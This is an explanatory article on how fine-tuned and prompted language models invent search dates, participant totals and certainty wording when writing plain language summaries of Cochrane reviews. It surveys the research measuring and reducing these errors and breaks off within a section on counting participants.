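# Errors in dates, participant numbers and certainty ratings in AI-written summaries of Cochrane reviews

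## What Cochrane plain language summaries contain and how models write them

Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical research, and it publishes a plain language summary with each review for readers without medical training. Many of these summaries contain a sentence like "The evidence is current to March 2015", meaning that the reviewers looked for studies up to that date. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft such summaries in seconds, but they sometimes make up the date in this sentence.

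If a model makes up a search date, such as March 2015, a reader can't spot the error from the summary alone. The date appears in Cochrane's stock wording, many Cochrane reviews do rest on searches from around then, and a wrong date doesn't clash with the rest of the summary as a wrong drug name might. To find the error, the reader would have to look up the search date in the review, and most people read the summary to avoid opening the review. Much the same is true of the number of participants and the certainty of the evidence, the other two facts that models tend to get wrong.

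### From search to summary

In a systematic review, reviewers search for all research on a question, appraise it and combine the results by a stated method. They begin with a protocol, a public plan that they write before they know the full results. They then search databases of published research, so the review does not include trials published after the search date. They keep the studies that meet the protocol's criteria, extract the data and judge how far flaws in each study could have distorted its result. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average across studies. Finally, they rate how certain the evidence is and draw conclusions.

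*Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), in the current edition of Cochrane's handbook, limits the main text of a Cochrane review to 12,000 words. Two shorter versions, the abstract and the plain language summary, circulate separately. The abstract, of at most 1,000 words, is for clinicians, patients and policy makers, and appears in medical databases. The plain language summary is for a wider audience of people with a health condition, carers, healthcare workers, and readers whose first language may not be English. Both are free online, and Cochrane has described them as often the first or only part of a review that people making health decisions will see.

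The abstract should already contain most of what a summary writer needs. Cumpston and colleagues require it to give the date of the last search whose studies the reviewers fully incorporated, the total number of studies and participants, and, for each outcome, the number of studies and participants and a certainty rating. A complete abstract therefore contains one participant total and several smaller counts that look just like it. It may also give only one of a review's several dates, since reviewers can search again shortly before publication without incorporating the new studies.

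### What the template asks for

Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, three writers whom Cochrane had hired to improve its plain language summaries, published the standard for them in January 2022. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* draws on feedback from more than 450 volunteers and on the writers' own work on over 160 summaries. Cochrane added the guidance to its handbook the same year, and the July 2026 edition of the reporting chapter still refers authors to it.

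A summary is 400 to 850 words long. It starts with a title, preferably a question, and two or three key messages, after which some people will stop reading. A short introduction follows, under a heading that fits the topic, such as "What is epilepsy?". The remaining headings are fixed. They cover the review's aims and its methods, followed by "What did we find?", "What are the limitations of the evidence?" and "How up to date is this evidence?". Writers may add a separate heading for the main results, but they must not recommend for or against a treatment.

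The rule on the search date is the simplest. The writer completes the template's sentence "The evidence is up to date to ..." with the month and year in which the reviewers searched for studies. Older summaries often use "current to" instead. The date has its own heading, so a person or model without the date is left with an obvious gap.

Under "What did we find?" the writer gives the total number of studies and participants, how long the studies lasted, where they took place and who paid for them. One model answer, on painful bladder syndrome, opens with 81 studies in 4,674 people. It adds that the largest study had 369 participants and the smallest 10, which is much more informative than the total. Pitcher and colleagues want writers to say whether there were enough studies and people to answer the question.

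The section on limitations is harder to write because it has to explain why the reviewers are not fully certain without using their technical terms. The writer avoids "risk of bias" and "low-certainty evidence" because readers told Cochrane that they did not find such terms easy. Instead, the writer says "We have little confidence in the evidence because" and gives the reason, such as that the studies were very small or that people in them knew which treatment they were getting.

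Throughout the summary, the findings must match those in the review, and the writer may not add new information. Pitcher and colleagues found that reading an unfamiliar review and drafting its summary took them about five hours, which partly explains the interest in having a model do it. Human authors also often miss parts of the standard.

### GRADE, one outcome at a time

Cochrane reviewers rate the certainty of evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. They rate the evidence for each outcome separately, so one review can contain different ratings.

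*Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) includes a table from a review of compression stockings on long flights. The table gives high-certainty evidence that stockings reduce symptomless deep vein clots, from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 among people at low risk. Certainty is moderate for clots in the veins near the skin, because the data do not rule out a small increase, and low for swollen legs, partly because the studies used an unvalidated measure of swelling. The number of participants also differs by outcome, with 2,637 for symptomless deep vein clots, 1,804 for clots near the skin and 1,246 for swelling. A writer who takes a figure from the wrong row will therefore make a false statement, even though the figure appears in the table.

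Certainty ratings can differ within one outcome. In a second example from the same chapter, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, the evidence that probiotics prevent diarrhoea has moderate certainty for children under five and low certainty for older children.

Reviewers base the starting rating on the type of study. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, start at high. Other studies of treatments start at low in Core GRADE, a streamlined version of the system that the BMJ published as a series in 2025, but *Core GRADE 4* (2025) allows reviewers to raise the rating of well-conducted ones that find a large effect. Reviewers then look for five problems. Risk of bias means flaws in how the researchers ran the studies, such as losing track of many participants. Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why. Indirectness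 means that the studies looked at somewhat different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in the question. Imprecision means that the studies had too few people or events to estimate the effect precisely. Publication bias is the suspicion that studies with disappointing results never appeared, and a typical reason to suspect it is a set of small, industry-funded trials. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one lowers it by two.

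Certainty ratings depend on judgement, including about whether a result is precise enough. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 52 fewer deaths to 6 fewer. If the reviewers decide that the smallest difference that matters is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole range exceeds it and they leave the rating unchanged, but if they choose 10, part of the range falls short and they lower the rating by one level, even though the data are the same. A person or a model therefore can't reliably work out the rating from the results alone and has to take it from the review.

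### The wording that carries the rating

A plain language summary can't use the phrase "low-certainty evidence", so its verbs have to convey the rating. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019) set out the system for this in *GRADE guidelines 26*. They held workshops with about 80 people and surveyed 110 producers and users of reviews. Their paper opens with a review of whether waiving fees gets more people to have cataract surgery. Uptake nearly doubled in the pooled results (a risk ratio of 1.94), but the certainty was low. Writing that waiving fees "increases" uptake would match the result but mislead readers about how certain it is.

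The table gives their wording for an effect of moderate size, next to the wording of Core GRADE six years later.

| Certainty | Santesso and colleagues | Guyatt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome | Treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | X probably (or likely) reduces the outcome | Treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome, or the evidence suggests X reduces it | Treatment may improve the outcome |
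| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X, or X may reduce the outcome but the evidence is very uncertain | We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit |

Core GRADE still uses a bare verb for high certainty, "likely" for moderate, "may" for low and an admission of not knowing for very low. At the moderate level it keeps only "likely", while Cochrane's 2022 guidance has only "probably". It also has fewer grades for the size of an effect. Santesso and colleagues had separate phrases for large, moderate, small and trivial effects, while Guyatt and colleagues distinguish only between an important benefit and little or none, or ask only whether there is any benefit. For very low certainty, Core GRADE has gone back to "we are very uncertain", even though respondents in the earlier survey had warned that readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred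 to describe the evidence as uncertain. None of these differences would make a correct summary wrong, so a checker who accepts only "probably" and marks "likely" as an error is being too strict.

I would put less weight on the wording for low certainty.

"The evidence suggests X reduces the outcome" sounds much firmer than "may", and 57% of respondents found "suggests" unacceptable in that wording. Santesso and colleagues still kept it as an option, but dropped "appears", which some respondents thought sounded supernatural. Of the respondents, 72% were specialists in review or guideline methods and 13% described themselves as readers of reviews, so this was not a test on patients. Pitcher and colleagues acknowledge that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different people, that "probably" has no single equivalent in Chinese, and that French has at least three ways to translate "may".

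Still, the code is in daily use. In November 2026 Cochrane announced that kangaroo care, in which a parent holds a small baby skin to skin, "probably reduces deaths and serious infections". In the table, "probably" means moderate certainty. If a summariser drops the word, the sentence is shorter and reads better, but it now implies high certainty. According to a neighbouring item, daily iron tablets "significantly" reduce the risk of iron deficiency anaemia. That word isn't in the table, so readers can't use the table to tell how certain the evidence is. Pitcher and colleagues caution that lay readers take "significant" to mean "important".

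### How a model produces the text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes, for every token it knows, the probability that this token comes next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and starts again. For a source x and a summary made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole summary is a product of these steps:

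P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The source appears in every factor, so it influences every word. But no factor stands for "and the source supports this".

Once a model has written "The evidence is current to", almost nothing but a date can follow. If the source gives March 2015 as the search date, a good model will put nearly all the probability on "March", because training makes models very good at copying from their input. If the source gives no date, the probability spreads over the months, and the model picks one anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. To avoid the error, the model would have had to start a different sentence, saying that the source gives no search date, and it will do that only if its training or instructions have made such a sentence likely.

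One of the two main ways to get a model to write these summaries is to train it on pairs of Cochrane abstracts and human-written plain language summaries of the same reviews. A corpus published in 2021 made thousands of these pairs available. Training adjusts the model so that each human summary becomes a more probable continuation of its abstract. The model learns the house style very well this way, but it also learns to include the kinds of fact that the human summaries contain. The people who wrote those summaries could draw on the whole review. When a summary contains a fact that its abstract lacks, training pushes the model towards stating facts of that kind without a basis.

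The other way is to prompt a general model, trained on a very wide range of text and then to follow instructions. The user pastes in the source and asks for a summary. This is far more flexible, because the user can add the template and the certainty table, supply the full review instead of the abstract, and ask for "not stated" wherever a fact is missing. Such instructions often make the requested output much more likely, but they don't guarantee it. A general model also draws on its training text, which may include an earlier version of the same review with an older search date and fewer participants. Cumpston and colleagues explain that authors who use AI to prepare a Cochrane review must report the tool, its version, the dates, the purpose and their reasons. A patient who pastes an abstract into a chatbot gets a summary with no such statement, and no editor checks it.

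Researchers call a statement in a model's output a hallucination when the source does not support it, even if the statement happens to be true. If a model guesses that the reviewers searched in March 2015 and they did, the date is still a hallucination because the model had no basis for it, and its next guess will probably be wrong. Writing "reduces" where the source has "may reduce" is also a hallucination, even if the rest of the sentence is right. Leaving out the search date is instead an omission, which a reader who knows the template can at least notice.

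Faithfulness is the agreement between a summary and its source. It is separate from readability, since a readable summary can still misreport its source. A participant total that appears only in the full review is a hallucination if the model received only the abstract, but a faithful report if it received the full review. Anyone who counts these errors therefore has to know first what text the model received.

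## Invented search dates in models trained on Cochrane summaries

The best-documented cases of invented search dates come from models that never received the part of the abstract containing the date. Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts*, knew of no large collection of medical texts in both technical and plain English, so they built one from the abstracts and plain-language summaries on Cochrane's website to train a simplification model. They cut the search dates out of the abstracts, apparently by accident, but left many of them in the summaries.

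### How the corpus lost its dates

After discarding dead links and oddly formatted reviews, Devaraj and colleagues had 7,820 abstracts paired with plain language summaries. The paired texts don't match sentence by sentence, but their results and conclusions tended to correspond, so the team kept only those parts.

This was easy for the abstracts, which have standard headings. The researchers kept everything from "Main Results" onward, which removed the background, objectives and methods, including the section on the search.

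The summaries had no standard headings, so the researchers used keywords to decide which text to keep. If a summary had subheadings, they kept everything from the first heading that contained "find", "found", "evidence", "tell us" or "study characteristic". If it had no subheadings, they kept everything from the first paragraph that mentioned a journal, study or trial in its opening sentences, or the whole summary if it was only one paragraph. They therefore kept any sentence about the search date unless it came before the starting point.

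Cochrane's *Introducing salt solution into the womb (amnioinfusion) to reduce complications*, a review of a treatment for infection around an unborn baby, shows the effect of these rules. The search date, 6 July 2016, is in both the abstract and the human-written summary. The rules remove it from the abstract, where it is under "Search strategy", but keep it in the summary, where it is under "What evidence did we find?", because that heading contains two of the keywords. As a result, the summary includes a date that is no longer in the source.

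Devaraj and colleagues then dropped pairs whose two texts differed too much in length, along with texts longer than 1,024 tokens, the most their model could process at once. They used 3,568 of the remaining 4,459 pairs for training, 411 for tuning and 480 for testing.

### What the models wrote

The model was BART, which has an encoder that processes the source text and a decoder that generates the output. Devaraj and colleagues started with a version already trained to summarise BBC news stories in one sentence, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the Cochrane pairs. They read the outputs for 40 randomly chosen test abstracts.

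The most common hallucination in every training setting tested was a statement that the evidence was current to a particular month and year. One output contains "The evidence is up-to-date as of February 2016", followed by a report of seven studies with 1,839 participants on treating blood clots at home or in hospital.

Devaraj and colleagues don't say how many of the 40 outputs contained an invented search date, so their reading can't give an error rate. The models didn't invent one every time. In the one test case printed in full, on tests for cervical cancer, the human summary has a search date of November 2015 and the source has none. Neither of the two model outputs printed beside it contains a date.

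They think the models learned the sentence from the human summaries, many of which state how current the evidence is even when the technical abstracts don't.

They don't say that their own cut made the problem worse, but this is a strong inference from the amnioinfusion review, whose full abstract contains the date. The cut can't explain every mismatch, though. Bakker and Kamps (2024), in *Cochrane-auto*, took ten random pairs from the corpus and tried to match each of the 98 summary sentences to something in the source. They failed for 30, of which 28 contained information from the full review that the source lacked. They attribute this largely to people writing the summaries from the full review, and only partly to the shortened abstracts.

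Invented search dates probably come mostly from training on shortened abstracts, because a full Cochrane abstract normally gives the date in its section on the search. Training the same model on full abstracts and on shortened ones, then counting the invented dates from each, would show whether this is right. Devaraj and colleagues trained only on shortened abstracts.

### Why training rewards a guess

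Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log P(y₁, …, yₙ | x), where x is the source and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the human summary. The loss is a sum with one term per token, because P is a product with one factor per token. Each term is low when the model gives a high probability to the human writer's token, whether or not the source supports that token.

Suppose that a share q of the human summaries contain a date sentence, that a share π(d) of those sentences give the date d, and that the source offers no clue to either. Let a be the model's probability of starting such a sentence, and p(d) its probability of then writing the date d. The average loss on these two choices, with the sum running over all dates, is

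−q ln a − (1 − q) ln(1 − a) − q Σ π(d) ln p(d)

This is lowest when a = q and p(d) = π(d). Any other set of date probabilities adds q Σ π(d) ln(π(d)/p(d)), which is never negative. So the best the model can do is learn and reproduce how often human writers include a date and how common each date is.

Here is a small example with made-up numbers. Out of 100 training summaries, 40 contain a date sentence, and only four dates ever occur.

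| Date (invented for this example) | Summaries with this date | Model's probability after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 16 | 0.4 |
| February 2016 | 12 | 0.3 |
| June 2014 | 8 | 0.2 |
| November 2017 | 4 | 0.1 |

The model summarises 100 new abstracts whose true search dates follow the same pattern. It writes a date in about 40 of them. The chance that a given date is right is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so about 12 of the dates are right by luck and 28 are wrong. All 40 are hallucinations by the definition used for faithfulness. Real search dates are spread over many more months. If 60 months were equally common, a guess would be right one time in 60.

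The same numbers show why the model doesn't learn to write that the date is unknown. With the probabilities in the table, its average loss on the date is 1.28. If it instead gave 90% of the probability to the words "an unknown date" and split the other 10% among the four months in the same proportions, its loss would rise to 3.58, because no human writer in the example used those words. Further training would make it go back to guessing a month.

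Devaraj and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which made common dates even more common. The method samples only from the most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability. If each date were a single token, November 2017 would drop out of the example, and the other three would share its probability. This tends to remove odd-looking dates, which might have made a reader suspicious.

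A real source contains some clues to its age, such as a recently approved drug or a newer style of reporting. These narrow the range of possible dates, so a trained model may do better than the raw frequencies would allow. They might indicate the right few years, but can hardly identify the month.

None of this applies when the source contains the date, since copying it then brings the loss on those tokens close to zero.

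### A penalty on jargon that reached the numbers

Devaraj and colleagues also tried to stop BART from copying technical language. They used unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty that makes a chosen set of unwanted words less likely.

To find the unwanted words, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell abstracts from plain language summaries by how often each token occurs. It was right 92.7% of the time. It gave negative weights to tokens typical of abstracts and positive weights to tokens typical of summaries. The digit "0" had the most negative weight, at −7.262. The percent sign had −5.379, "95" had −4.593 and "1" had −3.685. Among the most positive were "people" (4.681), "searched" (2.407) and "current" (1.984).

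The penalty applies to the set S of tokens with negative weights. Each token s in S, with classifier weight w(s), gets a share of the penalty

w′(s) = exp(|w(s)|/T) / Σ exp(|w(r)|/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens r in S, and T is a "temperature" that controls how far the penalty concentrates on the worst offenders. At the chosen value of T = 2, the digit "0" gets about four times the penalty of "95" and about 38 times that of a token whose weight is close to zero.

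The unlikelihood loss is then

−Σₜ Σₛ 1(s, t) · w′(s) · log(1 − P(s | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here 1(s, t) equals 1 if s is the token that the model currently ranks first at position t, and 0 otherwise, so a token is penalized only when the model is about to write it. Before weighting, the penalty rises from 0.69 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.5 to 2.30 at 0.9. Devaraj and colleagues multiplied the whole term by a constant, α, and added it to the ordinary loss. They settled on α = 100.

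The formula also penalizes the model for digits that belong in the summary, such as a correct "0" in a participant total. Only the ordinary loss pushes the model towards writing them.

The penalty largely misses the date sentence. "Searched" and "current" have positive weights, so they are not in S. BART's vocabulary also has single tokens for recent years, so the model can write "2016" without using the penalised tokens "0" and "1". The published list covers only the most extreme weights, so the year tokens may still carry a smaller penalty. The method was meant to remove jargon, but it discouraged the model from copying real figures and did little to stop it from inventing a date.

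At α = 100, with weights from the Cochrane classifier, the outputs became easier to read. Their Flesch-Kincaid score, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs, fell from 13.4 without the penalty to 12.0 with it, compared with 13.1 for human summaries. The share of four-token sequences copied from the abstract also fell, from 79% to 49%, compared with 14% in human summaries. But the average output shrank from 228 tokens to 164, while human summaries averaged 255.

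Larger values of α gave shorter and more readable summaries that left out more of the findings. They also produced more misspellings, repetition and hallucinations, and the invented date sentence was especially common. From α = 1,000 upward the text became badly incoherent. Devaraj and colleagues don't explain why invented dates became more common. A likely reason is that making tokens typical of abstracts less probable makes tokens typical of summaries more probable, and few sentences are more typical of a Cochrane summary than the one about how current the evidence is.

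Still, a model can copy numbers from the source and attach them to the wrong measure. In the cervical screening example, the source gives the share of precancerous changes that each of three tests detects as 89.9%, 62.5% and 72.9%. The model without the penalty gave 89.9%, 96.6% and 90.3%, which are the source's figures for how often each test correctly clears a healthy woman. A reader would conclude that the conventional smear test misses about 3 in 100 of these changes, when the source's figure is nearly 38. The model with the penalty avoided this mistake by leaving out all the percentages, but its summary didn't tell the reader how good any of the tests were.

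### NapSS and the same missing dates

Two years later Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NapSS*, tried to improve on these results with a two-stage system. First, a classifier picks out the abstract sentences that most resemble what a plain language summary would contain. Then BART rewrites those sentences, using a list of key phrases from the abstract meant to keep the narrative in order.

Lu and colleagues used the same 4,459 pairs and the same split, and trained BART to reproduce the same human summaries, so the mismatch remained. If anything, it grew, because BART now received only some of the sentences from an already shortened abstract, while the human summaries still contained their dates.

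Yet readers rated NapSS as more factual. On a scale from 0 to 2, computer scientists gave it 1.66 for factuality and the earlier model with the penalty 1.17. Two people with medical backgrounds, who scored the cases on which the first group had disagreed most, gave NapSS 1.28 and the earlier model 0.99. These scores cover the whole summary, including whether it left out anything important, so a system can score higher and still invent dates. Lu and colleagues don't discuss dates, but they advise against using fully automated models for medical texts.

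In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) returned to the same corpus and noticed that some human summaries had the phrase "The evidence is current to" with a date that the source lacked. They wrote a program that checks whether each date, number, proper name and medical condition in a summary also occurs in the source. If any doesn't, the summary counts as containing a hallucination.

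By this measure, 68 of the first 100 human summaries in the test set contained an unsupported detail, as did 69.3% of BART's outputs after ordinary fine-tuning. By the calculation above, the two figures should be close if the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. The match may be partly luck, because the measure covers far more than dates and can also flag details that are merely worded differently.

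Flores and Cohan print several models' summaries of one test abstract. They don't name the review, but the 34 women, the treatment and much of the wording match the amnioinfusion review, whose search date was 6 July 2016. Ordinary BART gave the search date as February 2019, and the model with the jargon penalty gave it as September 2016. NapSS gave May 2017 and, a few sentences later, March 2017.

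All four dates are wrong and later than the review itself, which appeared in the eighth issue of 2016. A reader given February 2019 would think the search covered two and a half years of research that nobody had looked at. One review isn't enough to show that invented dates are usually too late. But Devaraj and colleagues collected their corpus around March 2020, so dates from 2017 to 2019 would have been common in the training data, and a model that repeats one of them for an older review will tend to give a date that is too recent.

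### Attempts to remove the mismatch

Flores and Cohan wanted to stop the model from learning from the unsupported details. They started with loss truncation, an existing method that skips training examples with an unusually high loss, on the assumption that those are faulty. After one round of training, Cochrane summaries with unsupported details did have a higher average loss than the others (0.651 against 0.437), but the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

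The difference was much clearer when Flores and Cohan looked only at names, numbers, dates and conditions. Within summaries that contained unsupported details, the average loss was 1.592 on the tokens of those details and 0.331 on the tokens of supported ones. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 20% for a typical unsupported token and 72% for a typical supported one. This makes sense because a model can copy a supported detail but has to guess an unsupported one. Ordinary words obscure the difference when the whole summary is counted, so they based the cutoff on the detail tokens alone.

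They also tried cleaning the training text directly, deleting either each summary sentence with an unsupported detail or the whole training pair. The table gives their results on the Cochrane corpus, along with ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an output shares with the human summary. The row labelled "NA (2023)" appears to be NapSS.

| Training method | Outputs with an unsupported detail | ROUGE-L |
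|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BART | 69.3% | 44.7 |
| Jargon penalty (Devaraj and colleagues) | 69.6% | 39.2 |
| NapSS, apparently (Lu and colleagues) | 73.8% | 45.4 |
| Loss truncation on whole summaries | 42.7% | 37.6 |
| Loss truncation on details only | 20.6% | 21.8 |
| Deleting unsupported sentences | 42.1% | 33.7 |
| Deleting whole pairs | 37.1% | 31.9 |

The best method cut the rate by more than two thirds, which is good evidence that the training text causes much of the problem. The jargon penalty made no meaningful difference, so the rise in hallucinations that Devaraj and colleagues saw probably occurs mainly at larger values of α.

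However, ROUGE-L fell by half under the best method, and some of that loss is visible in the amnioinfusion example. Both versions of loss truncation avoided inventing a date, but the version that looked only at details wrote about "transabdominal amniotics". The version that looked at whole summaries combined two separate statements into a nonsensical one, reporting that it found no trials of a certain technique "outside of clinical trials". The program that counts unsupported details would not necessarily catch either mistake, so the 20.6% is a rate for added details and not for errors in general.

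Deleting sentences did not prevent a false date in the same example. The resulting model's summary gave 31 May 2017 as the search date and 31 December 2017 as the date to which the evidence was current. Perhaps the program failed to recognise some dates in the training summaries and left their sentences in. Deleting whole pairs prevented a false date here, but it left only 245 of the 3,568 training pairs, far fewer than the 68 in 100 would suggest. Flores and Cohan had made that count after removing by hand common words, such as "disease", that the program mistook for specific conditions. The automatic cleaning lacked this correction, so it probably deleted many sound pairs.

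Bakker and Kamps used a similar method for the Cochrane-auto corpus. They used a model to match each summary sentence to a source sentence and deleted the summary sentences that had no match. This should remove separate sentences about the search date, but a date could survive inside a sentence that otherwise matches. They acknowledge that even correctly matched sentences can contain information that the source lacks. They also kept only pairs that matched well overall, which reduced an updated corpus of 5,585 pairs to 1,085. They scored their models for readability, simplicity and similarity to the human summaries, and did not count dates.

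Deleting the date from the human summary teaches a model to leave it out. This prevents a false date, but the reader still doesn't learn how old the evidence is, which Cochrane requires the summary to include. Putting the date back into the source is the better fix.

Bakker and Kamps (2025), in *Section-level Simplification of Biomedical Abstracts*, built a corpus that would allow this. They divided the summaries of about 7,700 reviews into the seven standard sections of an abstract, including one on the search, and matched each section with the corresponding section of the abstract. When tested on 22 summaries that they had sorted by hand, their method put 14 of the 15 sentences about the search in the right section.

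One of Bakker and Kamps's examples is a review of blunt surgical needles. Its abstract says that the reviewers searched two databases until May 2011 and the others until September 2010, while the human summary gives only May 2011. A model trained on such pairs would have to learn which date to report, but the correct date would at least be in the abstract. Bakker and Kamps left training such a model to future work.

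### Prompted models

All the invented dates described so far came from BART models fine-tuned on Cochrane summaries. Most people who ask for a summary today prompt a general model, and the evidence about those models is much less direct.

CLEF, a European conference that runs competitions for text-processing systems, has set a task on the wider problem of "overgeneration", meaning text that a model adds without being asked. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track* (2025) describes the task and a new corpus of matched Cochrane abstracts and summaries. In *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*, Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) compared model outputs with their sources and with human summaries to detect and count such additions.

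For the following year's competition, Condrey (2026, *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*) prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to simplify Cochrane text one sentence at a time, with seven worked examples and an instruction to add no explanations or new information. The entry scored highest among systems that worked sentence by sentence. The score compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with a human simplification, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

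This set-up gives the model little occasion to invent a search date, because it has to rewrite one sentence about results, not fill in a template with a heading for the date. The task and the instruction guard against invented dates, but Condrey's method of choosing among the model's candidate rewrites of each sentence doesn't. The largest weight, 40%, went to how many of the source's words a rewrite kept, which an invented date doesn't change. Another 15% rewarded words common in Cochrane summaries, such as "evidence".

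Condrey also built a detector for overgeneration. An invented date would count as "ungrounded injection", one of its error types, but the results don't separate dates from other additions.

Results from another competition suggest that instructions and short inputs don't remove the risk. In the PLABA track of TREC, a US evaluation series, systems rewrote biomedical abstracts in plain language. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the most fluent systems were generally also rated highly factual, which is an improvement on the BART models. But large, convincing hallucinations still occurred, even when a system was working on a single line of the source.

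The 69% from the BART experiments counts many details besides dates, and it comes from models whose training text taught them to add such details, so it isn't a reliable error rate for today's chatbots. A fair test of prompted models would give them abstracts without the search sections, ask for a complete summary in Cochrane's template and count the dates they include. It should also use the intact abstracts, because a model that always writes "not stated" would invent no dates but would never tell readers how old the evidence is.

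## Participant totals that the source never gave

A prompted model has been tested directly on whole summaries for participant totals, though not for search dates. In *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 summarise ten systematic reviews, and three of the summaries gave a number of participants that was not in the source. The reviews came from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a government body that supports reviews of medical evidence, rather than from Cochrane, but the prompt drew on both organisations' guidance. Claude 2 came out in July 2023 and is far behind current models, so the test is now mainly useful for what it suggests about how the error arises.

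### Two prompts, three invented totals

The ten reviews were published between 2021 and 2023 and covered a range of topics and methods. Ovelman and colleagues made a PDF of each review's executive summary and gave Claude 2 only that PDF.

The first prompt asked for plain language at a US sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, in at most 850 words, with a fixed order of sections, active verbs and inclusive wording. Claude 2 consistently wrote 550 words or fewer, so the researchers sent a second prompt asking for more information. This prompt also asked for the number of studies and patients if the first version lacked them.

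One researcher then compared each result with the executive summary, and another checked the assessment. They called an error minor if a statement was not completely correct but didn't threaten overall understanding. They counted as major any mistake in the numerical results, any number that did not appear in the executive summary, and any pointedly misleading statement. A summary failed on accuracy if it had one major error or more than three minor ones.

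Three summaries reported the results accurately, four had one to three minor errors, and three failed because they gave a participant total when the executive summary had none.

Three in ten is a very rough figure because it comes from so few summaries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Ovelman and colleagues also don't say how many of the ten executive summaries lacked a participant total, so the rate at which Claude 2 invented a total when the source lacked one is unknown. If only those three lacked a total, the rate would be 100%.

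They also don't print the invented totals or compare them with the full reports, so readers can't tell how far off the three were. Under their definition, even a correct guess is a major error. So is a total that the model correctly worked out from other figures in the text, which seems harsh. They call the three cases only a "potential" hallucination.

### Why asking for a number can produce one

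The second prompt asked for the counts only when the first version had left them out. A total may have been missing because the source didn't contain it, so the second prompt was probably used mostly where the correct response was that the executive summary gave no total. Ovelman and colleagues don't report which prompt led to the invented totals, but the second is the more likely cause.

An instruction to include the number of patients implies that there is one. The most direct way to comply is to start a sentence like "The studies included a total of", which needs a number to complete it, just as "The evidence is current to" needs a date. The BART models learned their date sentence in training, whereas here the user asks for the number. A model also has more information for guessing a total than for guessing a month. It may know that the review covers 30 drug trials, which often have several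 thousand participants between them. A guess based on this will look reasonable, so the error is harder to spot.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) isolated the effect of requiring an answer, though not in medicine. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to social media posts. The input included counts of likes and replies but no reply text, so it did not show what the reaction was. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a form with a required field for the overall mood.

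In a second test, on customer support calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in all 20 trials. The mood field accepted only a fixed set of answers. GPT-5.5 never invented a quotation from the customer, because the quotation field accepted free text and the model could write that no quote was available. A field that accepts only a number would be as restrictive as the mood field, so software that fills in a form and then builds the summary from it may be riskier than a chatbot writing prose.

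The format is only part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a reaction to the posts in 98% of trials even in prose, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Usman asked for moods and opinions, not participant totals, so these percentages don't apply to medical summaries.

Ovelman and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model not to predict a number the text doesn't explicitly report, but they didn't test this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested a similar instruction on questions that the supplied material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 140 of the 196 question parts that the material didn't cover when the prompt lacked the instruction, and on none when the prompt included it.

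That would prevent the false total, but the reader still wouldn't know how many people took part. Ovelman and colleagues point out that Claude 2 could have read the full reports, which probably contained the totals. But a full report contains many other counts of people, and a model can pick the wrong one.

### Which people count

A hypothetical review of breathing exercises for adults with asthma includes three trials. The researchers reported one of them in two papers, the second giving longer-term results.

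| Trial (all figures invented) | Papers | People randomised | Analysed for flare-ups | Analysed for quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 240 | 210 | 180 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 92 | not measured |
| C | 2 | 160 | 148 | 130 |
| Whole review | 4 | 500 | 450 | 310 |

The participant total is 500, the number of people the three trials randomised. The result for flare-ups is based on 450 people, because some dropped out or missed an appointment. The result for quality of life is based on 310, because trial B didn't measure it.

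A summary is wrong if it gives 450 as the participant total or 500 as the number of people analysed for flare-ups. Treating trial C's second paper as a separate trial counts its 160 people twice and gives a total of 660 instead of 500. Adding the numbers of people analysed for the two outcomes gives 760, which counts most participants twice.

If the source gives only the two outcome counts, 450 and 310, nobody can work out the participant total from them. A faithful summary could still say that at least 450 people took part, which is more useful than giving no figure and much better than guessing.

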